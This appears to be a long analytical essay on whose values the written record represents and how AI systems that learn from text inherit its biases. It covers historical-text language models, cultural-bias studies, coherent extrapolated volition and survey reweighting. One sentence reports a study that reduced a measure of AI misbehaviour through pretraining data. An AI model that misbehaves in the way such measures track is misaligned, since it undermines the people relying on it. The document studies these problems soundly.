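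A vivid but less rigorous example comes from 2021, when OpenAI's GPT-3 had gone through very little post-training. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) report asking it to summarise texts from several cultures. Its summaries presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, Angela Merkel's appeal to help refugees as a case for controlling immigration, and Simone de Beauvoir's feminism as dating advice. It summarised United Nations documents more faithfully, perhaps because committees had already removed anything distinctive from them. These are a few chosen cases, and nobody can repeat them because the model no longer exists. But GPT-3 replaced some views with more familiar ones even though the original views were in the text it was summarising.

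How long a value lasts seems to depend on the content of later training. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) started with a Llama model trained on synthetic documents about compassion for animals, then trained it either to be helpful or to write code. The compassion faded with helpfulness training but survived coding training. The paper also cites Tice and colleagues (2026), who cut a measure of misbehaviour from 45 to 9 per cent by adding text about well-behaved AI to pretraining, though post-training weakened the effect.

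If that holds generally, the written record will have the most influence on subjects that post-training doesn't address. Developers have strong reasons to check what a model says about immigration, but few will have checked what it assumes about how a servant should receive her employer's charity.

Even where post-training applies, it does not necessarily make models more representative. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026) cites Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who found that models trained on human feedback leaned towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated Americans with high incomes.

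### Whether surveys measure a model's values

Much of this evidence comes from giving models questionnaires, and some researchers doubt that the answers mean much. Röttger and colleagues (2024), whose work Xu and colleagues cite when discussing the limitations of their own, found that models may answer differently when they can reply freely than when they must pick an option. Small changes of wording can also change the result. A model trained on WildChat will often decline to take sides on immigration, but a yes-or-no question forces it to choose, so the researcher may record an attitude that no user would ever see.

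The objection is a good one against any result that depends on a single wording. It is weaker against Ceron's team, who used 72 versions of every statement, and weakest against the work on written answers. Bhatia, Seth and Wingate, each working with colleagues, let models write freely and still found that the models favoured some views or groups. Some products also ask models to choose between options, such as the voting assistants that Xu and colleagues mention, which show the user the model's choice.

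But free writing does not establish what a model would do. A model that praises frugality in an essay may spend a user's money carelessly when booking a flight. In all of these experiments, models only wrote and chose answers, so the results are evidence about what models express, not what they would pursue. Surveys of people have a similar weakness.

The model's own opinion may not matter to a preference learner. A model that favoured enclosure every time could still be useful if it correctly predicted that four-fifths of the villagers who cannot write would oppose it. A better test is to ask models what other people would think and check the predictions.

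The few results of this kind are not very encouraging. Atari and colleagues asked GPT for ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly listed personal traits, as WEIRD people do when they describe themselves, although people in much of the world more often mention their family and their place in it.

Howard and colleagues showed models pictures of the same person in different surroundings, asked what the person's values were, and compared the answers with the World Values Survey. Several models reversed the survey's relation between wealth and respect for authority, and larger versions of one model made the same mistake. These were fairly small open models judging strangers from photographs, so the best text models may well do better. But a learner that relied on these models would have been wrong about how the values of rich and poor people differ, even if it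 had asked about each group separately.

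## Models trained only on old texts

If models take their values partly from their training text, a model trained only on old text should express old values. Several research groups have recently built such models, each using only text that is supposed to predate a cutoff date. They are a hard test of what we can learn about the values of people in the past from the written record, because we can no longer ask them.

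### Varnum's proposal

Psychologists cannot give questionnaires to Vikings or ancient Romans. In a 2024 opinion piece in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Michael Varnum, Nicolas Baumard, Mohammad Atari and Kurt Gray proposed training language models on historical text and using them as stand-ins for past populations. Varnum has said that the idea came from studies in which chatbots replaced modern participants. In one, ChatGPT's simulated results for 70 survey experiments correlated at about 0.9 with the real ones. Researchers could calculate that figure only because real people had also taken part, so they cannot check simulated Vikings or Romans in the same way.

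Varnum admitted that the bias of surviving texts toward elites is a "really vexing challenge" for the proposal, and that reweighting the models' answers would correct it only imperfectly.

Asking a modern model to answer as if it were 1913 would be much cheaper than training one only on old texts. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had GPT-4o continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A program trained to date prose most often placed the continuations in the twenty-first century, and showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help. Continuations from a smaller version of GPT-4o, retrained on period passages, fooled the program but not people. When experts had to pick the genuine period passage out of four, they chose it 56 per cent of the time and the retrained model's imitation 30 per cent.

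The experts had more trouble when they saw one answer at a time and had to decide whether somebody could have written it in 1914. They agreed on 79 per cent of the answers, but this is only moderate agreement because they chose "plausible" far more often and so would often have agreed by chance. One difficulty was deciding how prejudiced a writer in 1914 should sound. Living experts are therefore an unreliable standard for judging a model of the past, particularly on values.

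Modern models are also trained on texts that describe how past events turned out. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* compares them to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war and the Holocaust that followed. A model trained only on texts written before an event has no hindsight about it.

### Talkie and its twin

In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, the largest model of this kind they knew of (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court judgments. They chose that cutoff because American copyright had expired on works up to the end of 1930.

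Talkie's developers also trained a twin with the same design and the same amount of computing on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. The twins differ only in their training text, whereas a commercial chatbot would also differ from Talkie in size, design and post-training. If Talkie's base model usually disapproved of married women taking jobs and its twin usually approved, neither the design nor the raters could explain the difference.

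However, the texts differ in kind as well as date. FineWeb contains forum posts and product pages, and Talkie's corpus contains patents. Some differences between the twins may arise because people post different kinds of writing now than they printed before 1931, even where opinion has not changed.

Scanning errors are another difference between Talkie and its twin. Everything in Talkie's corpus began on paper, and software had to convert scanned pages into text. In a scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "everything" came out as "everytliinff". Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text like this learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to about 70 per cent. The twin didn't have this problem, so an odd answer from Talkie to a moral question may show that it learned badly rather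 than that it learned different values.

Scanning errors probably skew the corpus as well. Scanning software makes the most mistakes on complicated layouts and dirty scans, so a cheap newspaper in narrow columns is more likely than a well-printed novel to come out as gibberish. Newer software reads such pages better, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

Later knowledge that leaks into the training data makes the twins more alike and hides differences between the periods, while scanning errors can create false differences. Leaks happen because some documents carry the wrong date and some old books have modern introductions. An earlier version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his legislation. The released version has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Nobody has measured how much leaks or scanning errors affect the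 models' values. One could at least estimate the effect of scanning errors by training another twin on web pages with similar errors added.

The chat version of Talkie is harder to interpret than the base model because its training relied partly on a modern model's judgments. Levine and colleagues first trained it on examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers. They admit that this inevitably makes its behaviour less true to the period, and one earlier version began answering in lists.

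In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), the historian Benjamin Breen asked the chat version of Talkie 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. He also asked 70 times for its profession, age and home. The answers were overwhelmingly male and often placed the speaker in London, with professions including physician, journalist and gentleman. They roughly match the people who published in English in the nineteenth century, although the etiquette manuals, one of them from 1859, may also have influenced them. The answers show whose voice Talkie uses by default, but it may still have learned something about other people, such as laundresses, from the gentlemen who wrote about them.

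### A 1913 model and a Polish one

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, worked harder to keep modern text out of their training data. They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from their scans. In post-training, they limited example answers to words from a historical source passage and a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

The corpus holds 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, and 97.7 per cent of it comes from books in Harvard's library. A view generally entered the corpus only if it appeared in a book that Harvard acquired and kept. The source closest to ordinary speech is probably the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, where servants and pickpockets testified, but they supply only about one token in 1,400.

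*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) is a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, and most of its documents are periodicals. Kocur trained three small models on it and warns that they reproduce the prejudices of the period, including antisemitic statements. This is unusually clear evidence that models get values from text, since neither raters nor modern web pages could have supplied the antisemitism.

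When a small model trained on old Polish texts produces antisemitic statements, this shows that such statements were common enough in print for the model to learn them. It is much weaker evidence about Poles in general, because it does not show how many readers agreed or what people who could not read thought. Most Jews in the Polish lands spoke Yiddish, so a Polish-language corpus contains a good deal of what others wrote about them but much less of their own writing.

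The choice of periodicals depended partly on which scans were available. Poland's national library holds the best press of the period, but its server blocked access to the scanned text when Kocur collected the corpus in the summer of 2026, so the models were trained on what other libraries had digitised. Kocur tried to correct a sample of passages by hand, but 45 per cent of them were too damaged to repair.

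Even finding leaks of later text takes historical knowledge. A search for modern names would flag "Stalin", which was also an ordinary surname in the Polish press of 1914, and one encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 only because 1289 had been misread. Kocur removed the leaks that could be identified and estimates that those remaining make up between 0.04 and 0.38 per cent of the corpus.

### The Chronologic benchmark

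*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write and reason like people of a given time and place. It has 866 questions based on 187 English-language sources from 1831 to 1930. In one, the model must answer as the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu would have in 1922 when asked how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced it themselves. One of the wrong answers, which gives Macaulay the credit, comes from a British colonial report of 1882.

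One way to score a model is to see whether it gives the real answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The base versions of Talkie and its twin got these results:

| Type of question | Talkie | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap in a passage | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing from a given point of view | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 44.0% | 34.1% |

Talkie beat every other model that Underwood's team scored this way. But each question has between three and seven wrong answers, so guessing would score roughly 12 to 25 per cent. On the questions about a particular point of view, which matter most for values, Talkie may have done little better than guessing. Much of its lead over the twin may also come from style, because a model trained on web pages assigns a higher probability to modern phrasing, regardless of the opinion expressed.

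Commercial models did far better when they could write their own answers. On questions that required writing from a particular point of view or in a character's voice, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and the chat version of Talkie 32.9, on a scale where genuine period answers average 90. The commercial models' remaining mistakes were often caricature, such as needless "thees" and "thous" or overly pious women. Caricature is a problem for anyone studying values because it exaggerates the largest differences between past and present.

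The *Chronologic* benchmark can show only whether a model matches what people published, so a model could score perfectly and know nothing about anyone who never appeared in print. Underwood and colleagues first sampled the same Harvard collection used for the 1913 model, then added books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and books published in cities such as Bombay and Dublin. They acknowledge that the benchmark still rests disproportionately on elite experience, and that a test for people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would be very hard to build.

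### The Time Machine experiment

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) studied how talking to Talkie affects living people. They recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain and assigned about half to Talkie and half to GPT-5.5. Participants chatted with their model and then predicted how it would complete four sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a job when her husband can support the household. Before and after these tasks, they rated on a seven-point scale how much people value being kind, honest, nice and good today, and how much people valued these traits 100 years ago.

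Participants who used Talkie lowered their average rating of people 100 years ago from 5.49 to 4.66. Among those who used GPT-5.5, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Ratings of people today hardly changed in either group.

Yakura and colleagues say that the experiment does not establish what people of the time believed. They describe Talkie as an extension of what people wrote and preserved, and warn against treating it as a person from 1930. But the participants seem to have treated its output as evidence about people in general. After reading what the model wrote on subjects such as interracial marriage and spanking, they lowered their estimates of how much people had valued kindness. If people who know they are talking to a program generalise this readily from writers to everyone, a machine trained on the same text might do so too.

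The twelve sentences also made the past look especially foreign because the researchers chose contested subjects. Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of them. The two models differ in size and fluency as well as in the date of their training texts, so Yakura and colleagues suggest comparing Talkie with its twin next time.

### Before opinion polls

Talkie's opinions are hard to check against surveys because Gallup's polls began only in 1935, more than four years after Talkie's cutoff. Yakura's team found an old Gallup question for only eight of the twelve sentences, in some cases from the 1960s. Talkie's answers matched public opinion on five. Coin tosses would match at least five of eight about 36 per cent of the time, so this result is almost no evidence either way. The three mismatches are no more informative, because public opinion may have changed after 1930.

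Other countries have even less data for comparison. The World Values Survey goes back only a few decades, as *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* points out.

Economic historians face a milder version of the problem when they use software to fill in missing facts. Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, recommend having experts check a random sample of the software's guesses against the sources and then correcting for the average error. They say that where no expert could supply the true answer, researchers can only compare the results with indirect evidence. This seems to apply to what a whole population privately valued in 1900.

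Models with later cutoffs would allow a better check. Ranke-4B, another family of historical models, includes versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and the last of these overlaps with a decade of polling. Researchers could give it Gallup's questions from those years and compare its answers with the poll results. Early pollsters interviewed too few women, Black people and poor people, so their results were also skewed. Even a good match would provide little evidence about 1800, when far fewer people could write.

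Thierry Poibeau argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) that these models reproduce the structure of surviving archives and do not simulate past minds or populations. The paper distinguishes claims about texts, public discourse and populations. In the Time Machine experiment, Talkie's output described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful" on the grounds that racial differences are hostile to harmony. For claims about texts, this is decent evidence that such sentences were common in English print before 1931. It is also some evidence about public discourse, because writers presumably gave that reason expecting readers to accept it.

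If a model trained only on old texts produces the claim that interracial marriage is wrong, that is poor evidence that most people at the time believed it. In 1930 most American states outlawed some interracial marriages, and couples who had married anyway had good reason not to write about it.

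## Whose values the record should represent

Even if historians established what most Americans privately thought about interracial marriage in 1930, a developer would still have to decide whether an AI built today should give those opinions any weight. Whether a collection of text is too old or too heavily English-language depends on which population it should represent, and there are several serious candidates.

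### Candidate targets

The simplest choice is for the record to represent everyone alive today. By that standard, almost everything written before 1940 counts too much, because its authors are dead. English and the few people who write most online comments also count too much.

If the target is everyone who has ever lived, the recent web has too much weight. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have been born, nearly half of them before the year 1, and only about 7 per cent are alive now. The writings of ancient priests and officials would also need less weight relative to the views of farmers, but most farmers left no record of their views. This target also includes tens of billions of people who died as small children, and it is unclear what representing their values would mean.

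A developer could instead count the people a particular system affects. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, suggest that the right target may depend on whom the system affects. A personal assistant that affects only its owner can reasonably follow the owner's preferences, but a system that could shape humanity's future should not depend on one person's whims. For a program that allocates disability benefits, a learner would probably give too much weight to what officials and journalists write about claimants. AI will also affect some who have written nothing, such as farm animals and people not yet born, so a learner would have to rely on what others wrote on their behalf.

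The last candidate is the values people would endorse on reflection, after learning more and hearing the arguments. By this standard, the record gives too much weight to text its writers would take back, such as a pamphlet based on a false rumour. One careful letter might deserve more weight than a thousand hasty posts.

Dale and Saad doubt that human preferences are a safe target, given humanity's moral record and the existence of sadists. The alternative is to specify a moral goal directly, such as treating everyone equally. But people disagree about which goal is right, and such goals are hard to put in a form a machine can measure.

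### The argument for equal weight

Many people's first thought is that a corrected record should count each person once. The argument for this has three premises.

- Premise 1: The learner's purpose is to serve everyone in the target population.
- Premise 2: No member of that population has a greater claim than any other to have their values counted.
- Premise 3: How much text people left depends on schooling, money, safety and luck, none of which gives anyone a greater claim.
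- Conclusion: A learner should give each person's values equal weight, however much text that person left.

The first premise is a choice, and a company that builds only for its customers could reject it. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, gives a more practical reason to weight everyone equally. People who disagree about almost everything might still accept equal weight as an obvious compromise. A reader's comment on the page replies that other compromises are just as obvious to those who would gain from them. A rich person might propose weighting people by their current influence, and a parent of many children might want to include future generations. Equal weight would also take influence away from nearly every AI researcher, investor and regulator, so it seems a poor way to avoid conflict. This is a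 good objection to equal weight as a compromise, but not to the moral argument for it.

The second premise is easy to accept, but it does not imply that everyone should have an equal vote on every question. If enclosing the common would take grazing away from 700 villagers and earn the other 300 a few shillings, the two groups have different amounts at stake. Arbital allows for this by letting a few people's strong preference outweigh many people's weak one. This is compatible with giving everyone equal weight if each person has the same total influence and can use more of it on the questions they care about most.

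Premise 3 is only partly true, because people also write more about what matters more to them. A villager who walks ten miles to find someone to write a petition shows how much they care about the common, and a learner that counts each person equally loses that information. But the squire's 100,000 words are mostly evidence that he had time to write.

### Text as considered opinion

Someone could object that a census of opinion is the wrong ideal. People answer a survey question in a few seconds, whereas writers draft, notice difficulties and revise. Opponents answer them in print, and later readers copy what they found worth keeping. If this process favours good reasons, the written record may be a better guide than an accurate poll to what people would endorse on reflection.

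People's considered statements may be better evidence of what they want than their choices, and experiments on choice give this some support. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of transitivity, the principle that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. People often violate this principle when they choose among many options, even though they accept it.

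But every stage of the process also selects for other things. Revision improves the prose of bad arguments too. Opponents can answer only if they can write and dare to disagree, and copyists keep what their patrons like.

Even a very careful writer can reason badly about other people's lives. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a podcast interview from Examining Ethics, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives the example of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French opponent of slavery. Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights immediately, because any delay would prolong a violation of their rights. He agreed that slavery also violated rights, but his plan would have made most enslaved people wait decades for freedom, partly to spare slaveholders from ruin. Anderson concludes that Condorcet was biased, and someone waiting to be freed would probably have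 noticed this bias sooner.

### Slavery

American slavery is a hard test for both approaches, because free people wrote most of the surviving texts and enslaved people had the stronger claim to be heard. Slaveholders wrote many volumes arguing that enslaved people were better off than Northern wage workers, whom an employer could dismiss in a bad year. A learner that rewarded persistence and literary polish would have rated many of these books highly. The fact that enslaved people ran away is evidence against the slaveholders' argument, and as Anderson told Examining Ethics, free workers did not go south asking to be enslaved.

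Weighting everyone's values equally does better, but the result depends on which population is counted. Enslaved people were a majority in South Carolina, so they could have outvoted everyone else there. In the United States as a whole, they were about 13 per cent of the population in 1860. If 58 per cent of free people had accepted slavery, a majority of the country's population would have accepted it even if every enslaved person had opposed it.

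Enslaved people had the stronger claim because they had far more at stake, which a headcount doesn't measure. On Anderson's view, everyone living under a moral rule must be able to accept it, and every escape or broken tool was a refusal to accept slavery. That standard condemns slavery however few people are enslaved. But slaveholders refused to accept abolition, so a learner also needs a reason to discount their refusal. Anderson's reason is that power biases people's judgement in their own favour. This is persuasive, but it can't be derived from counting texts.

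Giving extra weight to a group's writing, such as that of people who had been enslaved, also works badly when powerful people decide which members of the group get into print. *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie, 2015) describes Jacobus Capitein, an African who was enslaved by Europeans as a child and later freed and educated in the Netherlands. In 1742 he published a defence of slavery that went through five editions within a year, largely because of who had written it. He hoped to reassure slaveholders, who obstructed missionaries because they feared having to free any converts. Giving extra weight to formerly enslaved authors in the Netherlands of 1742 would have made the record more favourable to slavery.

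### Abolition

The history of abolition seems to support weighting views by quality rather than by how many people held them. A few writers rejected slavery long before most free people did, and their texts were a better guide to later opinion than a poll at the time would have been. In 1688, Quakers in Pennsylvania issued what Ryrie calls the world's first unreserved denunciation of slavery. Opposition remained a minority view until the late eighteenth century, so a fair poll of free colonists in 1740 would have found little of it. Between 1787 and 1791, petitions against the slave trade gathered about 1.5 million signatures in Britain, which had about 12 million people.

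That minority would have been hard to identify at the time. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who moved to Pennsylvania in the 1730s, once denounced slavery at a meeting and stabbed a Bible in which he had hidden a bladder of red juice. He also opposed capital punishment, alcohol, tobacco and tea. A learner in 1740 that trusted Lay on slavery would have had no obvious reason to distrust him on tea. We remember Lay because his main cause won, and we have forgotten many equally earnest people whose causes lost.

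Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging a change in moral opinion by how it came about, without assuming the right answer in advance. If people changed their minds by learning something, for instance by reducing a bias or trying a new way of living, that is a reason to think the change was progress. A learner could apply this by giving more weight to views that people formed after hearing from those affected.

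British abolition only partly passes Anderson's test. Philip Quaque, an African-born Anglican missionary who worked among slave traders, told abolitionists what the trade was like. In 1783 the public learned that the crew of a slave ship, the *Zong*, had drowned 131 captives to claim the insurance. But Ryrie thinks the cause became urgent because many people believed Britain's defeat in America was God's punishment for the slave trade. Most readers today would call the first two learning and the belief about God a mistake, yet all three turned opinion against the trade. The test is also harder to apply to animals and future people, who cannot tell anyone what they object to.

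### WEIRD models and human rights

The conflict between representing people and respecting their rights also appears in research on language models. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) gave five models multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and measured how closely their answers matched those of people in each country. Three of the models then judged whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three models judged it to be one.

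The table's second column gives the rank correlation between how well a model matched a country and whether that country is Western. The other columns give the share of answers that violated each charter.

| Model | Western lean | Universal Declaration | ASEAN | Arab | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
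| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues report that less WEIRD models, such as BLOOM and Qwen, were more likely to give answers that violated human rights. Under the Universal Declaration, the violation rates for those two models were 2 to 4 percentage points higher than GPT-4's. For example, BLOOM and Llama-3 agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man.

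The pattern is weaker than it appears. GPT-3.5 leaned furthest towards Western countries, yet it violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights about as often as Qwen. It did worse than BLOOM under all three regional charters. It also agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is.

The scoring is also rough. One answer counted as a violation said that authorities fairly often prevent opposition candidates from running, which describes a country's elections without approving of them. The judges agreed with a human check on 91 per cent of 150 answers, but if about 14 per cent of answers are violations, a judge that never found any would be right 86 per cent of the time. GPT-4, which scored best, was also one of the judges.

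The study does not show that adding non-Western text to a corpus makes a model less respectful of rights, because the five models differ in size and post-training as well as in text. BLOOM, as first released, had no training on human ratings. The study also does not show that Western text is a safe default, since Western newspapers and sermons defended slavery for centuries.

A developer cannot assume that a more representative model will be fairer. In one survey, 91 per cent of New Zealanders said that a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23 per cent of people in Tajikistan. A model should report the 23 per cent when describing Tajik opinion, but it should not use that figure to decide whether a Tajik woman whose husband beats her deserves protection when she asks for advice.

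### Extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known attempt to aim at what people would want on reflection. Yudkowsky illustrates the proposal with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so an assistant that understood Fred would give him box B. Similarly, a very advanced AI would work out what everyone would want on moral questions if they knew more, thought faster, had the character they wish they had and had matured together. It would then act only where the results largely agreed.

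An AI that extrapolates human values has to start from particular people. When a reader asked whether it would extend trends in the wishes of current and historical people, Yudkowsky answered that it would use a detailed model of each individual. Arbital's version starts from everyone alive, including young children and uncontacted tribes. It leaves out the dead because the living are a simple group to agree on and could decide, on reflection, to include the dead. A project that started from a language model would extrapolate the values of a different population, the people who wrote.

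Yudkowsky also worried that perhaps only 20 per cent of people care about kindness, and that we overestimate the share because people like to pass on stories of kindness and history books leave most people out. If so, an AI that started from everyone's values might reach a much crueller result than readers of those books would expect.

Whether reflection would remove the effects of a biased starting point depends on how reflection works. In the village, 30 per cent of people support enclosure, but 65 per cent of the texts do. Suppose reflection means learning facts that count against enclosure, and each round persuades half of the remaining supporters to change their minds. After five rounds, support is about 1 per cent if we start from the people and 2 per cent if we start from the texts, so the bias has almost disappeared.

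Now suppose that reflection means discussion, and that in each round every villager adopts the majority view among three people chosen at random. If a share *x* supports enclosure now, the share after the next round is

$$x' = x^3 + 3x^2(1-x)$$

If support starts at 30 per cent, discussion lowers it to 22, then 12, and eventually zero, but if it starts at 65 per cent, discussion raises it to 72, then 81, and eventually 100. A 35-point error in the starting level therefore grows to 100 points.

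Yudkowsky allowed that different starting points might lead to different stable results or to much the same one. In LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he says that an AI that finds several possible results should keep acceptable options open and not choose among them itself. But an AI that started only from the village's texts would find one result, with everyone in favour. The biased starting point would look like perfect agreement, so it would not trigger the safeguard.

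Arbital adds another check, in which the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors can veto the result. This guards against a cruel majority, but the contributors to an AI project are probably even less representative of humanity than the people who write.

History gives some reason to doubt that reflection always leads people to the same conclusions. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that no lasting or successful moral campaign against slavery existed before the British one of the eighteenth century. If abolition had been inevitable, several societies should have started such campaigns independently. The Netherlands had much the same Bible and theology as Britain, but abolitionism hardly affected it, and it kept slavery until 1863.

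This is only moderate evidence against convergence. Real societies never had the knowledge or freedom from self-interest that Yudkowsky imagines. Britain's campaign also influenced other countries, so we can't know what they would have done without it.

### The case against learning from observed preferences

Rodemann and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from the problems of sampling. They argue against aligning an AI to observed human behaviour before its release, whether the observations come from text or from ratings. They would instead use principles stated in advance, or correct the model after release once people can see how it behaves. Their argument has four main steps:

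1. Samples of human preferences contain errors from selection, which more data of the same kind does not reduce.
2. Training before release mixes the errors with everything else the model has learned, so they are hard to find and remove later.
3. People's preferences change in response to AI systems, so a model may be learning preferences that earlier models helped to create.
4. Even accurate observations record people's mistakes, such as the intransitive choices they would disown if someone pointed them out.

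Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1950 shows that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of mild conditions. For example, suppose three villagers must choose between enclosing the common, keeping it and selling it. One ranks the options in that order, the second prefers keeping, then selling, then enclosing, and the third prefers selling, then enclosing, then keeping. Two of the three prefer enclosing to keeping, two prefer keeping to selling, and two prefer selling to enclosing, so giving each villager equal weight is not enough to settle the choice.

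Rodemann and colleagues' own evidence comes from text written by GPT-2 using two methods of choosing each next word. One method produced text that was statistically closer to human writing. The other scored higher on a formula that rewards coherence and variety. Human judges preferred the second method's text for coherence 66 per cent of the time and for fluency 59 per cent of the time. Imitating what people write is therefore different from giving them what they like to read. But this evidence depends on people's observed preferences, so it is an awkward argument against relying on them.

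Stated principles also reflect who wrote them. Nearly everyone accepts transitivity, but it doesn't settle whether to enclose the common. Principles with more content are usually written by a small, well-educated group. Yudkowsky objects to such lists because people have hundreds of drives, and an AI given ten commandments would disregard everything its programmers forgot to include. Corrections after release have a similar weakness, because the people who inspect a model are also only a sample of the population.

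Rodemann and colleagues concede that learning from observed preferences often makes models more useful and cheaper to run. They also consider giving up alignment altogether where the goal is scientific discovery. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, became stronger than an earlier program trained on human games. But Go has rules that determine the winner, and a village deciding how to use its land has nothing comparable.

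Their argument is strongest against treating a sample of preferences as if it represented everyone. Statisticians can reduce many of these biases by making assumptions about the people they did not observe, and Rodemann and colleagues want them to state those assumptions openly. For example, a learner might assume that the villagers who dictated petitions held the same views as those who could not write and stayed silent. If that assumption were stated, anyone who knew the village could dispute it.

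## Correcting the estimate by modelling who writes and when

A historian with a census could correct the record with simple arithmetic if the villagers who dictated petitions thought like those who could not write and stayed silent.

### Weighting the village's texts

Half of the 200 literate villagers left a text, and so did 10 of the other 800, or one in eighty. Inverse-probability weighting counts each text as many times as it takes to stand for everyone like its author, so a literate villager's text counts twice and a petition counts 80 times. If *y* is 1 for a text in favour of enclosure and 0 for one against, and π is the author's inclusion probability, the estimate is

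$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_i y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i} = \frac{70 \times 2 + 2 \times 80}{100 \times 2 + 10 \times 80} = \frac{300}{1{,}000} = 30\%$$

Poststratification reaches the same figure by estimating support within each group and averaging the groups by their true share of the population. With *N*ᶜ people in group *c*, and a bar for the share of the group's texts in favour,

$$\hat\mu = \sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}\,\bar y_c = 0.2 \times 0.70 + 0.8 \times 0.20 = 30\%$$

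Survey designers know each person's probability of inclusion because they choose it, but a historian has to estimate it for the written record, which nobody designed. The usual method, described in *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella, 2025), combines the sample with a census or a representative survey and fits a model that uses people's traits to predict who ended up in the sample. Sometimes a census gives only separate totals, such as how many villagers can write and how many are women. A method called raking then adjusts the sample's weights to match one total, then the other, and repeats until both fit.

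All of these methods rely on the people who wrote resembling the silent members of their own group. Suppose that, among villagers who could not write, only opponents of enclosure petitioned. All ten petitions are then against enclosure, and the corrected estimate is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0, or 14 per cent. This is 16 points too low, but the uncorrected count of 70 texts in 110 is 34 points too high, so weighting still helps. If only supporters had petitioned, weighting would have made the estimate worse, raising it from 73 per cent to 94.

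The amount of bias that weighting removes in practice depends on the traits used. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a Korean simulation of election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic bias. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) measured how faithful a language model's written reasoning was on a full set of problems, so the true score was known. The score was higher on the problems the model had solved, and weighting those problems by their number of steps removed only 23 to 34 per cent of the difference.

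One remedy is to use more traits. Rubin argued in 1977 that the more investigators know about people's backgrounds, the more confident they can be that known traits account for who responds. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reply that this has no general foundation. An extra trait can also make a correction worse. Suppose a village club admits anyone who has written about enclosure or who opposes it. Members who haven't written about it must all oppose it, whatever the writers think, so weighting by membership would create a bias that weighting by literacy alone avoids. Traits like this are probably rare, and Rubin's advice is sensible for most surveys. It is less useful for old letters and web pages because they seldom come with more than one or two traits.

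### Rare texts and missing groups

Heavy weights make an estimate unstable. Suppose only two petitions survive, so each stands for 400 people. The corrected estimate is then 14, 54 or 94 per cent, depending on whether neither, one or both favour enclosure. If petitioners are typical of their group, the chances of these results are 64, 32 and 4 per cent. Weighted by those chances, the estimates average exactly 30 per cent, but none of them is near 30.

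The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured this instability with an effective sample size, which for texts with weights *w* is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

The original 110 texts have an effective sample size of about 16, meaning they are worth about 16 equally weighted texts. With two petitions, the 102 remaining texts have an effective sample size of about three. Unlike the effective sample size from Meng's identity, this one does not account for bias.

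Researchers often cap extreme weights. If the historian capped each text's weight at 20, the estimate would vary less, but in the original village it would rise from 30 to 45 per cent.

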